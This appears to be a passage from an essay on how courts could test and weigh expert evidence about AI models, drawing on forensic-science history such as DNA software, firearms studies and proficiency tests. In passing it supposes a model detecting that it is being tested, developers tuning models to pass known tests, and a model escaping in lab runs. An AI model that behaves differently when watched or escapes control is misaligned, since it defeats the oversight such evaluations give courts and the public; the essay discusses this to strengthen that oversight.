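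Evidence from medicine suggests that requiring researchers to register their main outcome in advance helps prevent false findings. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large US-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 published before 2000, when registration was not required, found a benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other research practices changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole difference. Chin, Growns and Mellor see parallels between the open science movement, which promotes registration, and reforms in expert evidence, because accepted practices in both fields had let false findings through.

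A plan should also cover the expert's own use of AI. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a decision in which a federal judge held that the prompts an expert's team had used to choose which documents she read were part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts.

The main drawback of fixing a test plan in advance is rigidity, because AI models often fail in ways that nobody anticipated. Courts can allow extra tests if the expert labels them as unplanned. A developer that sees the plan early could also adjust the model to pass the tests, so the expert should file the plan with the court under seal.

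### Access and repeat tests

DNA software shows the benefit of giving both sides' experts access to a system. New York City's medical examiner used its own program to analyse mixed samples, and courts accepted the results for years. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to show the code to the defence, whose expert found that the program left some data out of its calculations without notifying the user. The office disputed that this mattered much. In 2020 New York's highest court ruled that a trial judge should have held a hearing on the program, because familiarity "does not always breed accuracy". Two years later the same court refused another defendant the source code of a competing commercial program, so access is not guaranteed. Access also costs money and may expose trade secrets or instructions for dangerous attacks.

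An independent laboratory can do more by repeating the whole test. The FBI and the Ames Laboratory, a government research centre, ran a second large study of firearms examiners. The part published in a journal gave false match rates below 1%. The unpublished part showed that examiners were much less consistent than those rates suggested. Examiners who looked at the same bullets or cartridge cases again reached a different conclusion 21–38% of the time, and two examiners disagreed 32–69% of the time.

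Two laboratories can still agree on a wrong answer, especially if the model detects in both that it is being tested. PCAST also pointed out in an addendum to its report that a study establishes a method's validity only for the kinds of problem the study included. Testing a model on small simulated networks therefore does not validate any prediction about a national power grid. Repeating a test may take weeks, and the developer has to keep the old version of the model running. A laboratory that publishes its test questions has to keep replacing them, because developers may train later models on them.

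### Experts who sit a test

A court could also test the experts themselves, as Cooke's method does. Forensic laboratories already use proficiency tests. A federal judge in Washington State found that an examiner who had failed such a test was not qualified to testify. A study of 20 years of fingerprint tests, cited by the National Academies, found surprisingly high rates of false matches and concluded that credentials and experience are often poor guides to skill.

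These tests may even make examiners look better than they are, because the samples are often easier than those from a crime scene and examiners know they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center addresses this by slipping invented cases into its examiners' ordinary work. A court could similarly give AI experts logs from several models without telling them which one has a planted fault.

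Good questions take a lot of work to write. Some well-known researchers would probably refuse to take part, since a bad score would count against them in every later case.

### Measurements and judgements

An expert's report could do a lot to prevent another Evans by putting the expert's measurements in one part and the inferences from them in another. The first part might state that the model escaped 12 times in 10,000 runs. The second might give the opinion that a later model will escape in ordinary use, with the reasons. The judge could then admit the measurement and exclude the forecast, and a later court could see exactly which part the ruling had approved.

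Careful wording alone offers limited protection. Cole and colleagues concluded that hair testimony that met the FBI's standards had been just as damaging to innocent defendants as testimony that violated them. In a 2020 experiment by Brandon Garrett, Nicholas Scurich and William Crozier, mock jurors convicted at mostly similar rates however cautiously a firearms examiner described a match. Only Judge Edelman's wording, that the gun could not be excluded, made a clear difference. An AI expert should therefore state any weakness in the evidence directly, for example by saying that nobody has tested whether an evaluation's results apply outside the laboratory.

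A judge who hears only the measurements may miss the most important warning, because a specialist's unmeasured hunch is sometimes right. Measurements and opinion can also be hard to separate, since choosing what counts as an escape is already a judgement.

### Orders that expire

A judge can limit the damage from a bad expert opinion by making an order temporary. A halt on a new model might lapse after 90 days unless the state returns with new test results. In the US, preliminary orders about prison conditions have worked this way since 1996, expiring after 90 days unless the judge makes specific findings and issues a final order. Fewer prisons were under court orders in the following years, but that doesn't show whether the right orders ended. There seems to be no direct evidence that expiry dates make decisions about technology more accurate.

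An expiry date on expert opinions is attractive for AI because models and safeguards change within months, so an opinion that was sound in January may be out of date by June. When an opinion expires, someone has to look at the evidence again, which judges failed to do with firearms evidence.

A court may end a justified order by mistake. If the chance of this is 10% at each renewal, the chance that the order survives four renewals is 0.9^4, or about 66%, so a dangerous model has roughly a one in three chance of being released within about a year. Repeated hearings also favour the side with more money. A developer could refuse access to the model until the order expires, leaving the state with no new evidence to present. The judge can prevent this by extending the order automatically for as long as the developer withholds what the state's experts need for their tests.
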